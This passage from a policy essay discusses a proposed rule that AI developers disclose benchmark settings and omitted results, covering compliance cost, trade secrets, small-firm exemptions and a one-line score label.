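Filling in the record should take little time, because the software that runs a benchmark already logs most of the settings. At half an hour per score, a table of 20 scores takes ten hours. Extra runs at default settings cost more, though usually less than the maximum-effort runs the developer has already paid for. Legal review would probably be the largest expense, since an executive who signs a list will want a lawyer to check it.

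Worse, that liability could lead developers to stop publishing scores and make claims too vague to disprove, such as "our most intelligent model yet". Some probably would, and the rule can't force them to publish. But they would lose a useful form of advertising, and independent scores would provide some of the missing information. The enforcer should track whether developers publish fewer scores after the rule takes effect.

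Developers will also object that the rule exposes trade secrets. A prompt or harness can be valuable, and a list of internal tests may reveal what a company plans to sell next. MLPerf lets companies keep some software private for products not yet on sale, as long as they identify the exact version. The model rule could allow a private harness if the developer labels the score accordingly, lets the checker inspect the harness and adds a score from a public one. For confidential benchmarks, the public list could give only how many there are and their general subject. Results on dangerous abilities could go to a government body instead of being published.

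A small developer may have nobody to spare for paperwork, so the rule could let companies below a certain revenue skip the list of omitted results if they write "unverified" next to their scores. They would still have to state the model, settings and attempts, which takes a few lines. Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, since Workado and Pieces were both small and their customers needed protection as much as anyone's.

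Few people will read 20 pages of settings before choosing a model. TPC puts the speed, price and availability date in a short summary and provides a full report for specialists. A launch score could similarly have a one-line label: "Heron 2, coding, 70.2%. Released version, default effort, one attempt, one run, public harness. 14 benchmarks completed, 9 published." The remaining details could go in a standard-format file that software could search for missing tests and changed numbers on launch day.
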